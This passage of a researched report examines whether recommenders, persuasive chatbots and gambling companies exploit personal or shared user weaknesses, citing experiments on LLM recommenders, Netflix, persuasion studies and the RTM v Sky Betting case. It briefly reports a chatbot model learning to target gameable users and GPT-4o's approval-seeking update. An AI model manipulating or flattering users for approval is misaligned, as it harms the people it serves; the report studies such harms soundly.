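| Random numbers | 1,313 | 840 |
| Full score | 837 | 169 |
| Average alone | 32 | 15 |
| Departure from the average alone | 1,830 | 699 |

Training on the full score made the recommendations much more alike. Random rewards hardly changed the number of different products recommended, so reinforcement learning alone was not responsible. When the conventional recommender ranked products itself, it put 3,407 different beauty products and 1,356 different sports products first. This shows that the scores contained information about individuals, but the language model failed to learn much of it.

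The likely reason is that a product's average score is easier to learn than each user's preferences. Suppose a shampoo scores 6 for one user and 4 for another, while a soap scores 3 and 5. A model that recommends the shampoo to both averages 5 without telling the users apart. Matching each user to the better product would raise that only to 5.5. Subtracting each product's average leaves the shampoo with +1 and −1 and the soap with −1 and +1. A model that treats both users alike then averages zero, and can improve only by learning who prefers what.

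Other tests support this explanation. Doubling the weight of the average left only 358 beauty products in first place. Removing the average from only the top 1% of products recovered 27% to 44% of the variety recovered by removing it from every product. But the average may not be the only cause, since training on the departures from the average alone still left fewer sports products in first place than before. Dividing each departure by how much that product's scores usually vary raised that number to 1,652.

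A company could easily miss this loss of variety. For beauty products, the share of users whose actual next product appeared in the top ten barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. But among users whose next sports product was only moderately popular, that share fell from 1.2% to 0.5%.

The main model had only 500 million parameters, and a larger one might learn more about individuals, though two others with up to 1.5 billion also lost variety when trained on the full score. Li and colleagues used past shopping data and did not measure harm. Neither a shampoo recommended to thousands of people nor a fishing reel that suits one person is an exploit. The experiment shows that optimization can drift towards shared appeal even when the reward contains personal information, but not that it finds personal or shared weaknesses.

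### How much tastes differ

A system can exploit personal differences only if they exist. Psychologists often measure them by having people rate the same faces, voices or artworks twice. Preferences that everyone has count as shared taste, while one person's departures from the others count as private taste if they recur in the second rating. Some people also rate everything higher, but *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* explains that researchers calculate this tendency separately. Like a general susceptibility to all items, it doesn't affect which item a person prefers.

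*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* provides the figures for a simple estimate. When people judged how dominant faces looked, one person's two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.62, while those of two different people had a correlation of 0.37:

shared part of stable taste ≈ 0.37 ÷ 0.62 = 60%

The other 40% is private. For judgements of whether a face was male or female, the same calculation gives 0.79 ÷ 0.87, or 91% shared. People agree much less about attractiveness. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* cites research by Hönekopp finding that only about half of the stable variation in ratings of facial attractiveness is shared. The paper itself found that preferences for voices were also highly individual.

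Averages conceal these differences. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* split its participants at random into two halves, whose average beauty ratings for a set of pictures correlated at 0.98. Two individuals' ratings correlated at only about 0.40. A company that tested its content on a panel could therefore get a very precise average that describes few of its users well.

Private tastes are not necessarily unusual, though. *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived* built a separate model of the face each of 80 people found attractive. These models differed mostly in a few shared ways, with three dimensions accounting for 74% of the variation in face shape and 97% in complexion. A recommender that has learned such dimensions from millions of users only has to work out where a new user lies on them.

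These studies measure only liking. Nobody seems to have divided compulsive use of particular content into shared and private parts.

### Feeds with less personalization

If personal appeal matters, removing personalization should reduce engagement. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated this for Netflix with a statistical model of two million users. They simulated how replacing the recommender would change the chance that a subscriber watches something on a given day:

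| Replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The kind of personalized method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

By these estimates, popularity accounts for about a quarter of the recommender's gain over random selection, and personalization for the rest. But most viewing would still happen if recommendations were random, partly because people can search or continue a series. The figures depend on the model, which predicted the results of a separate randomized experiment fairly well.

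*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. It compared people whose recommender was frozen for 60 days with people whose recommender received the company's regular improvements. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2%. Plays shifted away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly towards other titles in the upper half of the popularity ranking. Plays of titles in the lower half hardly changed.

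Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a title's value to a user is its popularity plus a personal component. A recommender suggests hits when it has too little data to predict confidently what else a user would like. Better methods need less data, so they first help titles that already have a fair number of viewers. A very niche title still has too few viewers to predict who would like it, and so few people prefer it that matching them better would change little overall. Netflix's improvements therefore seem to have come from matching tastes that many subscribers share, rather than tastes peculiar to one person. Both Netflix studies come from teams that worked for the company.

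Personal data made a larger difference to online shopping. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes an experiment with about half a million visitors to an Alibaba site. For half of them, the homepage recommendations did not use personal data, and these visitors clicked on recommended products 75% less often. According to the business school CKGSB, the number of products recommended fell from 4 million to around 280,000, and 1,000 products filled 90% of the slots. Page views fell by about a third. However, shoppers have very different needs, so the fall in clicks doesn't necessarily mean they have different weaknesses. Someone looking for a bicycle pump will ignore an advert for a pram simply because they don't need one.

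News experiments suggest that a little personal data provides most of the benefit. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) found that personal data was much more effective than aggregate data, but that the benefit of more data soon diminished. Users whose reading was closer to the average engaged more, whereas the personal-exploit hypothesis suggests that the algorithm should gain most from unusual readers, whom a human editor serves badly. An earlier version of the study, *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019), found that the human editor did better than the algorithm when there was little data about the individual.

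Personalization can still make users less alike, even though Li and colleagues' language model converged on a few items. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a field experiment on Spotify, found that more personalized recommendations raised engagement, narrowed what each person listened to and made listeners differ more from one another.

Experiments with chronological feeds are harder to interpret. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that moving consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed substantially reduced the time they spent on the platforms. But this change removes ranking by popularity as well as by personal data, so the result doesn't show which of the two held people's attention. A chronological feed is also personal to some extent, because users choose whom to follow.

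Turning personalization off may not undo its effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarizes a seven-week experiment on X. Switching people from a chronological feed to the platform's ranked feed increased engagement, but switching them back had no comparable effect. People had followed new accounts while using the ranked feed and kept following them afterwards. A test that removes personalization for a few weeks could therefore underestimate the effects personalization has already had.

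### Tailored persuasion

Experiments on persuasion can compare a tailored message directly with a generic one, and the best-known result seems to favour tailoring. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports a debate experiment with 900 people. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Its opponents had 81% higher odds of agreeing more after the debate (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the personal information, GPT-4 did about as well as human debaters, according to Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*.

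The 81% figure compares a personalized GPT-4 with a human debater, not with a generic GPT-4. GPT-4 had a clear advantage over human debaters when it had personal data and no clear advantage without it, but this doesn't prove that the data made the difference, because the gap between the two results could be smaller than it looks.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, directly compared conversations with and without personalization. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations without personalization moved opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personalization added 0.43 points, or about 5% of that effect, and no method added more than one point. The methods were giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on personalized conversations,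 and using a reward model that took personal data into account.

The reward model is the most similar of these to the optimizers in a feed. It learned from more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind, and the system then sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 drafts. This added 2.3 points for open-source models. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. The most effective appeal thus did not depend on who was listening.

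However, even the generic models could read what people wrote and answer their objections, so the study measures the benefit of extra personal data, not of all adaptation to the individual. GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points with a fixed message and by 3.6 points more in conversation. Some of that difference may come from adapting to the person, and some from presenting more arguments.

Most other evidence is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which messages tailored to up to nine attributes worked no better than a good generic message, but also studies in which matching a message to someone's psychological profile helped. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two experiments. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so personalizing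 can backfire when a system misjudges the recipient.

Many of these experiments used crude profiles, so tailoring could become more effective as the data improve. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports that most research on personalized persuasion has targeted a single personality trait, and that more precise information about people's values would probably work better.

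A small experiment used much more immediate data, people's heart rate and pupil size. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while a virtual reality headset measured both. Before they knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it received the measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without.

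When the chatbot received heart rate data, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the data and the instructions. The chatbot asked fewer questions in these conversations and made more plain statements. If a more assertive style persuades people in general, the improvement could have come mostly from that style, not from tailoring to each person. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate would test this.

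A persuasive message doesn't make anyone dependent, so longer contact matters more for compulsive use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user from a survey, and some had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and the increase was the same in all three groups. Personalization also didn't make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a final task meant to measure over-reliance.

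Exploratory analyses also found some smaller differences. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the chatbot that had memory, and people accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions. If memory does encourage people to reveal more, the chatbot will have more to personalize with later, but five days may be too short for this to have much effect.

### When personal exploits are likely

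A simple formula shows what a system needs before it can benefit much from personal appeal. Let *S* be the variance of shared appeal across items, *P* the variance of personal appeal, and *k* the share of *P* that the system can predict. If both kinds of appeal follow bell curves and the system already knows the shared part, the best item it can find for a user has an expected pull of:

pull = *z* × √(*S* + *kP*)

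The number *z* rises with the number of items the system can choose from, and is about 3.2 for 1,000. With 1,000 items and *S* and *P* both equal to 1, roughly the balance found for attractive faces, the formula gives:

| Personal variation the system can predict | Pull of the chosen item | Part of the pull that is personal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 0% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 9% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 33% |
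| All | 4.6 | 50% |

Even with perfect information, half of the chosen item's appeal is shared. This shared appeal is about 2.3, below the most popular item's 3.2 but far above average. This suggests another reason Netflix's improvements favoured moderately popular titles over obscure ones.

Personal exploits therefore require large differences between people. If *P* were a tenth of *S*, perfect prediction would increase the pull by just 5%. People's tastes in faces and voices seem to differ enough, but it is unknown whether their weaknesses do. The small benefit of personal data in political persuasion could mean that people differ little in what persuades them, or that the models could not predict the differences.

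The system also needs enough signal about each person. Feeds can identify broad interests quickly. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) set up TikTok accounts that searched for a topic and watched 25 videos. Sports betting then made up 44.5% of the next 200 videos shown to the betting account, and fitness made up 38% of those shown to the fitness account. These accounts watched every video on their topic and skipped all others, which gives a clearer signal than most people do. Many people also share a weakness for topics such as sports betting.

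A weakness that nobody else has is much harder to find, because the system can learn about it only from that person's own responses. Measuring even a moderate effect on one viewer could take hundreds of clips, as the earlier calculation for A showed, and brain-guided generation has not yet removed this limit. In the simulated chatbot study, the gameable users were a small minority, but their notes described them in similar terms, so whatever the model learned from one also worked on the others. The study therefore shows a model targeting a type of person rather than finding a weakness unique to one. Current feeds and chatbots have enough signal to target types, and those that keep months of someone's history may also be able to find weaknesses unique to that person.

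A system also needs a wide search space, since it can't exploit a weakness unless it has content that appeals to that weakness. Large video platforms have millions of clips, and a chatbot can write almost anything. But a wider search needs more signal, because the system learns less about each option when it tries more of them on one person. If it uses other people's responses to narrow the options, it returns to weaknesses that groups share.

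Finally, the reward must not account for later regret. Without this condition, a system that selects for personal appeal could just as well find cello lessons for the cellist. Chatbot developers often combine approval with scores for accuracy or safety, which limits the problem, although the GPT-4o update showed that the balance can fail. Feeds optimized for engagement meet the condition more fully. Netflix, for example, uses plays and thumbs-up ratings to gauge whether members will stay, but neither shows whether members later regret the time they spent watching.

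## How gambling companies profile customers, for profit and for protection

Online gambling companies record what each customer deposits, stakes and loses, which is closer to a record of harm than a video service's data on plays and watch time. From the same data, a marketing model predicts who will spend more after receiving an offer and a protection model predicts who is losing control, and the two can easily pick out the same person.

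### How much revenue comes from a few customers

*Patterns of Play* (2022), a study of about 140,000 British online accounts by the research organisation NatCen and the University of Liverpool, found that 5% of accounts produced about 86% of betting revenue. Such figures can exaggerate how concentrated spending is, because revenue is stakes minus winnings. Customers who come out ahead reduce the total, and a ranking by money lost places some people near the top because they had an unlucky year.

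Heavy spenders don't necessarily have a gambling problem, and estimates of how much revenue comes from people who do are uncertain. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines, with a plausible range of 22% to 60%. In 2020 a House of Lords committee said that 60% of the British industry's profits came from the 5% who had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. Estimates like these usually depend on surveys, in which people misremember what they spent, and on where researchers draw the line between being at risk and having a problem.

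The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling (2024) estimated that about 80 million adults worldwide have gambling disorder or problem gambling. Among adults who play online casino or slot games, 15.8% may have gambling disorder, compared with 8.9% of those who bet on sports. Fast, continuous games may cause more problems, but people who already have a problem may also prefer them.

Spending on loot boxes, which are paid random rewards in video games, is similarly concentrated. *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close, Spicer and colleagues, 2021) combined surveys of 7,767 buyers. The top 5%, who spent more than $100 a month, accounted for about half of all spending, and roughly a third of this group scored as problem gamblers on a standard questionnaire. The biggest spenders did not earn more than other buyers, so higher income doesn't seem to explain their spending. The surveys can't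 show whether loot boxes lead to gambling problems or attract people who already have them.

### Scoring customers for profit

With revenue this concentrated, a company has good reason to identify its most profitable customers early. It can predict a customer's value (how much they will lose over the coming months), their risk of churn (leaving for good) and their response to a particular offer. In *Customer churn prediction in the online gambling industry* (2013), Coussement and De Bock tested churn models on poker players at the betting company bwin and recommended using such models to retain customers.

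In 2021 the New York Times reported on the records of one Sky Bet customer. After he stopped gambling, the company's software labelled him a customer to "win back", marked him as likely to open certain promotional emails, and estimated that he would be worth about $1,500 if he started again.

The third kind of prediction matters most for people who are losing control. Suppose a company can give any of three customers a free bet that costs it £10. The figures are invented:

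| Customer | Expected loss without the free bet | Expected loss with it | Company's gain after the £10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on one match a week | £12 | £15 | −£7 |
| Wealthy regular with a fixed budget | £400 | £402 | −£8 |
| Deposits again soon after losing | £150 | £260 | +£100 |

The wealthy regular is the most valuable customer, but the free bet hardly changes what he does. A model that predicts how customers respond to offers therefore picks the third customer. The model has no variable for addiction, only variables such as the time between a loss and the next deposit. But returning to win back losses is one of the diagnostic signs of gambling disorder, so a model built to find profitable responses can end up selecting people with the disorder. As in the theory of profiting from naivete, most of the gain may come from spending that the customer never planned.

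Many people chase their losses, so a gambling company can train a model on past customers to recognize the pattern in a new one, without having to discover a weakness unique to that person.

### Sky Betting and the customer known as RTM

The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) describes how a British company, trading as Sky Betting and Gaming (Sky), tracked and marketed to a problem gambler. The courts call him RTM to protect his identity.

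RTM activated his account in April 2017 and clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning browser. Sky sent him no direct marketing at first. On 26 July it recorded that he had changed his preferences, and the marketing began two days later. In March 2018, shortly before Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, Sky began asking its customers to consent again. Its records show that on 6 April RTM scrolled through new terms and a privacy notice, ticked boxes to confirm that he had read and accepted them, and kept his marketing preferences as they were. He remembered none of this, and told the court that if he had ticked the boxes, it would have been to make the material go away.

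Sky profiled customers mainly from their transactions. It used cookies to personalize advertisements on social media and other companies' websites, but there was no evidence that it used them for the direct messages and offers RTM complained about. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, a bulletin by barristers, calls the profiling and marketing exceptionally sophisticated.

By early 2019 RTM had overcome his gambling problem. He later sued Sky, arguing that it had used his data without valid consent and that its personalized marketing had fed his compulsion and increased his losses.

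On 23 January 2025 the High Court ruled in RTM's favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that the 2018 procedure gave Sky good grounds to think that most customers who ticked the boxes had made a real choice. But she held that a company relying on consent must be able to prove it for the particular person who challenges it. She found that RTM had hardly thought about the boxes and that his consent was bound up with his craving to gamble, so it was not freely given and Sky had acted unlawfully throughout the period. She left compensation for a later hearing. RTM's lawyer, Ravi Naik, hoped the judgment would be a warning to online gambling companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Sky Betting Illegally Collected Gambler’s Data, Court Rules* (2025).

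The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby, with whom the other two judges agreed, held that the test of consent is objective. A company has to prove two things:

- The customer made a statement or took a clear action, such as ticking a box, that signified agreement.
- This agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Courts judge consent from the communications between the company and the customer and from the general nature of their relationship. For example, the European Court of Justice has ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't show consent, because the user may never have noticed it. Ticking an empty box after a clear notice can show consent, even if the customer is desperate to get to the slot machines.

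Warby began with the wording of the legislation, which defines consent as an outward indication of a person's wishes, and found that earlier cases and official guidance supported an objective test. He also reasoned that if consent depended on a customer's inner state, no system could guarantee it, because a company can't know about every addiction. The same problem would arise for sellers of alcohol, and even when a customer ticked a box because a blackmailer was forcing them to. The Court of Appeal also found the trial unfair to Sky, because RTM had never argued that his addiction invalidated his consent and Sky had had little chance to answer the point.

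### Fairness to vulnerable customers

Sky and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had proposed a middle position, that a customer's gambling problem could affect consent if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Warby rejected this too, because courts would have to determine how far the problem impaired the customer's choices and what the company knew, and the company would have to disprove each point.

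Besides consent, data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly. Warby suggested that it might be unfair to process someone's data when the company knew, or should have known, that a disability or outside pressure had compromised their ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's code for protecting vulnerable people. Warby added that if customers tell a company about such a condition, their agreement might no longer count as unambiguous.

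These remarks don't bind later courts, because RTM had not put his case that way. But Sky's lawyers had conceded something similar at the trial. Companies can sometimes process data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. The lawyers accepted that a gambling company could not use this basis to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. The trial judge made no finding that Sky had such grounds.

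The law firm Lewis Silkin advises companies that detect signs of vulnerability to document how they respond, since continued marketing could be unfair even with valid consent. A high score from a harm-detection model might well be such a sign, in which case a company that ignored high scores would be in a weaker legal position.

RTM's claims of unfair processing and breaches of other data protection principles remain undecided. The Court of Appeal also put off deciding whether his agreement in July 2017 met the objective test and whether the 2018 procedure was generally good enough. The UK Supreme Court granted him permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026 (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). He had asked it to decide two questions of procedure and whether consent is purely objective. If the permission covers the question about consent, the test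 could still change. No court has yet decided whether the marketing made him gamble more.

A badly designed consent banner can fail even the objective test. Sky accepted that the way it obtained consent to cookies in 2017 was inadequate, and the problem is still common. *Just 14% of UK Gambling Sites Are GDPR Compliant on Cookies* (Tupikova, 2026) reports an audit of all 624 gambling websites licensed in Britain, which found manipulative designs on 86% of the consent banners and no way to reject cookies on 24%. Fixing the banners would give customers a real choice, but it would do little for someone who, like RTM, clicks through them without reading.

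### Training a model to detect harm

To train a harm-detection model, a company needs examples of customers who do and don't have a gambling problem. One source is self-exclusion, in which customers ask the company to bar them. This label is easy to collect and comes from real decisions, but a model trained on it learns to predict who will ask to be barred. A customer in serious trouble who never asks is labelled as not having a problem, while someone who self-excludes in anger after one bad bet is labelled as having one.

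A questionnaire labels problem gambling more directly. Luquiens and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking online poker problem gamblers with player account-based gambling data only*, invited all active players on the French poker site Winamax to complete the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which asks nine questions about behaviors and feelings such as borrowing money to gamble and feeling guilty about gambling. Of the 14,261 players who responded, 18% scored 5 or more, which the researchers counted as problem gambling. They then built a model to predict which players would score 5 or more from their account data. The warning signs included losing more than €45 in 30 days, playing more than 60 sessions in that time and playing at several tables at once.

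The model had a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flagged 80% of the problem gamblers, and a specificity of 50%, meaning that it correctly left half of the other players unflagged. For 1,000 players like those in the study, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem gamblers | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| Other players | 410 | 410 | 820 |
| Total | 554 | 446 | 1,000 |

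Only 144 of the 554 flagged players, or 26%, would have a gambling problem, which is not much better than the 18% the company would find by choosing players at random. If 3% of customers had a problem, the same model would flag 24 problem gamblers and 485 other people, so fewer than one in 20 flagged players would have a problem.

A company can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which it acts. Suppose a stricter threshold raised specificity to 95% but lowered sensitivity to 40%. If 3% of customers had a gambling problem, the company would flag about 60 of every 1,000 customers, and 12 of those flagged, or one in five, would have a problem. It would miss the other 18 customers who needed help.

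The right threshold for flagging a customer depends on what the company does next. A false alarm matters little if it only stops a promotional email, but much more if it closes someone's account. So a company could use a low threshold for withholding offers and a higher one for phoning the customer.

Any threshold would leave some errors. A company normally sees only its own accounts, so losses spread over five sites may look moderate on each. RTM gambled on various platforms, though mostly on Sky's. A customer's risk can also change within days. Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026), in *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*, describe behavioural addictions as fluctuating states of vulnerability rather than fixed categories. They favour systems that monitor people continuously and offer support when it is needed, though they list weak validation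 among the field's main problems.

### Trials of contacting customers

Detection helps only if the company's response works. Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2019) tested a response in *Reaching out to big losers*, a randomized trial at Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. From the 0.5% of customers who spent the most in a year, they formed 1,003 groups of three similar people. In each group, they assigned one person to get a phone call about their spending, one to get a letter with similar feedback, and one to get no contact.

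The researchers measured theoretical loss, which is the amount staked multiplied by the share the company keeps on average from that game. This measure removes most of the effect of luck. If a customer stakes 1,000 kroner on a game where the company keeps 10%, the theoretical loss is 100 kroner, even if the customer wins.

| Group | Change in theoretical loss over 12 weeks |
|---|---|
| Phone call | −29% |
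| Letter | −15% |
| No contact | −3% |

The phone call therefore reduced gambling by about 26 percentage points more than no contact, and the letter by about 12. The reductions lasted for a year, according to a follow-up paper. These are large effects for one brief contact, but Norsk Tipping's records don't cover foreign websites, where people may have moved some of their gambling.

In the trial, Norsk Tipping contacted its biggest spenders whether or not they had a problem, so it didn't test a model for detecting harm. A friendly call about actual spending does little damage if the person turns out to be fine, so a company may not need a sophisticated model for its very highest spenders. It would need one to find people with low incomes whose losses are ruinous for them but small by the company's standards.

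Personalized feedback doesn't always work. In *The Efficacy of Three Modalities of Internet-Based Psychotherapy for Non-Treatment-Seeking Online Problem Gamblers* (2016), Luquiens and colleagues randomly assigned 1,122 Winamax players with gambling problems to a waiting list, emailed feedback about their gambling, a self-help programme, or the same programme with guidance from a psychologist. They found no significant difference between the groups, but more than 80% of the participants dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The dropout rate does suggest that sending people help they haven't asked for is not enough to make them use it.

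### Who acts on a warning

A commercial company that copied the Norwegian phone calls would lose revenue whenever they worked. If a customer would otherwise lose £10,000 in a year and the call reduced this by 26%, the company would give up £2,600, plus the cost of the call. The Guardian reported in 2020 that one operator received 83% of its deposits from the 2% of customers in its VIP scheme, based on figures collected by Britain's Gambling Commission. For a company like that, a model that flagged its VIPs would threaten most of its business.

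British licence rules now require online operators to act automatically on strong signs of harm and to stop marketing to the customers who show them. Some American bills would go further and restrict AI in betting. But a rule that applies only to flagged customers gives a company a reason to flag fewer people, especially if the company designs the model and sets the threshold.

Customers who sue for negligence have had little success. The Court of Appeal's *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* concerned a landlord who, according to the law firm Bird & Bird, lost over £1.4 million with the betting company Betfair. Psychiatrists agreed that he had a gambling disorder, but the trial judge found that Betfair neither knew this nor ought to have known. When the company asked whether he could afford his losses, he had shown that he was wealthy. Checks on income or property can identify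 customers who spend more than they can afford, but they can also reassure a company about a rich customer who can't stop gambling.

The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) concludes in its briefing on the case that operators owe gamblers no general duty of care but must intervene if they know, or ought to know, of a gambling problem. A second case tested how far these obligations extend. Luke Ashton died by suicide in April 2021, and his family sued Betfair. Claims Journal's *UK's Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers* (2026) reports that the family alleged Betfair had worsened his gambling disorder by encouraging him to bet, which Betfair denied. Evidence at the 2023 inquest indicated that Betfair's automated monitoring had rated him low risk.

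The High Court dismissed the family's claim in November 2026. It refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care, according to *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026). *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thinks the ruling matters mainly because it limits when a court can treat an operator as having known about a customer's disorder.

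If liability depends on what a company knew, a model that detects more customers with gambling problems creates legal risk as well as reducing revenue, so a model that misses people may protect the company. To counter this, regulators could survey a random sample of a company's customers, as Luquiens and colleagues did with poker players, and compare the answers with the company's risk scores. This would show how many people with gambling problems the model had rated as safe, and whether it missed more of them among the customers who lost the most.

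## Safeguards in a system's objective, training and testing

Gambling companies mostly look for harm among existing customers. Developers of feeds and chatbots can act earlier by changing what a system is trained to maximize, how much it may change its users, and what information it has about them. They can also test for harm to small groups of users before release.

### Ranking by what people say

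The most direct alternative to counting clicks is to ask people whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou asks some viewers this about the video they are watching. The question appears on about 0.5% of views and viewers answer it less than 2% of the time, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the much larger volume of watch-time data would outweigh these answers. The engineers therefore trained a separate part of the model on the answers and used its predictions to adjust the main ranking.

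Facebook Reels asks viewers how well a video matches their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), ranking videos by viewers' predicted answers led to more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, so this ranking gave more weight to personal appeal. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen.

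In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, academic researchers Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative rankings of posts on Facebook, Reddit and X without the platforms' help. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension, which re-ranked posts for most of them. Four of the five alternative rankings aimed to reduce political hostility, for example by favouring compassionate posts. The fifth added news stories to increase people's knowledge of the news.

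| Field test | Length or size | Change in use | Change in what users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, satisfaction (two settings) | 7 days | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | "Satisfied" answers +0.93% and +0.53% |
| Facebook Reels, interests | Over 10 million users | Total engagement +5.2% | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% |
| Meta, intention to return | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.03% | "Not interested" feedback −2.6% |
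| Prosocial ranking | Six months | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Slightly worse experiences, no effect on well-being |

None of the three survey methods reduced engagement. People may have watched more because the videos were better, but that doesn't show that the surveys protect compulsive users. Kuaishou's question can appear after seven seconds of a video, long before a user could regret spending the whole evening on the app. The question about how likely users are to return is even less suitable, because someone who opens the app every night despite resolving not to could honestly answer "very likely".

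Bakhshi and colleagues chose that question because the answers predict behaviour. Adding them raised the accuracy of predictions about who would return the next day from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video was worth the viewer's time, which is closer to value on reflection, did not significantly improve the predictions. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict return visits could therefore discard the question that best reveals an exploit.

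*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the platforms already used surveys about individual posts. One platform's predictions of people's answers typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2, which means they explained about 4% of the variation. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models coincided with better long-term retention, though others did not. Models that reduce use may be less likely to be deployed in the public feed or to appear in a published paper.

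Short tests can also overstate how much a safeguard reduces engagement. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's. When Facebook removed some quality rules for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies usually run launch tests for one or two weeks, and a test of that length could have led YouTube to drop the change.

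The lack of an effect on well-being in Stray and colleagues' experiment is also normal. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The effects are clearer on narrower measures, such as whether teenagers have received unwanted messages from strangers. Tests of safeguards against compulsive use should therefore include questions about it.

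### Regret and delayed ratings

Few studies of recommender systems measure users' regret, or what they lost by following a recommendation. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) explains that "regret" in this field usually means what the platform loses by recommending the wrong items while it is still learning.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a survey in which young adults used a mock feed of eight posts, then divided a fixed number of coins between kinds of content according to how much of each they wanted to see. Participants showed a gap if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. A real feed could use the same comparison to find content that holds a person's attention against their stated wishes.

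Users' stated preferences are also an imperfect target. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm chose for them. Ranking by stated preference reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with them.

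Asking people a week later would give them time to notice regret, but a feed that waits a week for every rating learns slowly. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that predicts a delayed outcome from early signs and corrects the prediction as more information arrives. In a live test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, the method did better than both optimizing short-term measures and waiting for the final outcome. Developers could use such a method to predict delayed ratings of regret. If they chose retention as the delayed outcome instead, the method would only make the system better at bringing people back.

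The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that the obstacle is partly organizational, because companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use. A team whose change reduced both regret and minutes watched might have trouble getting it approved.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Even a safeguard meant to reduce use can become training data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group.

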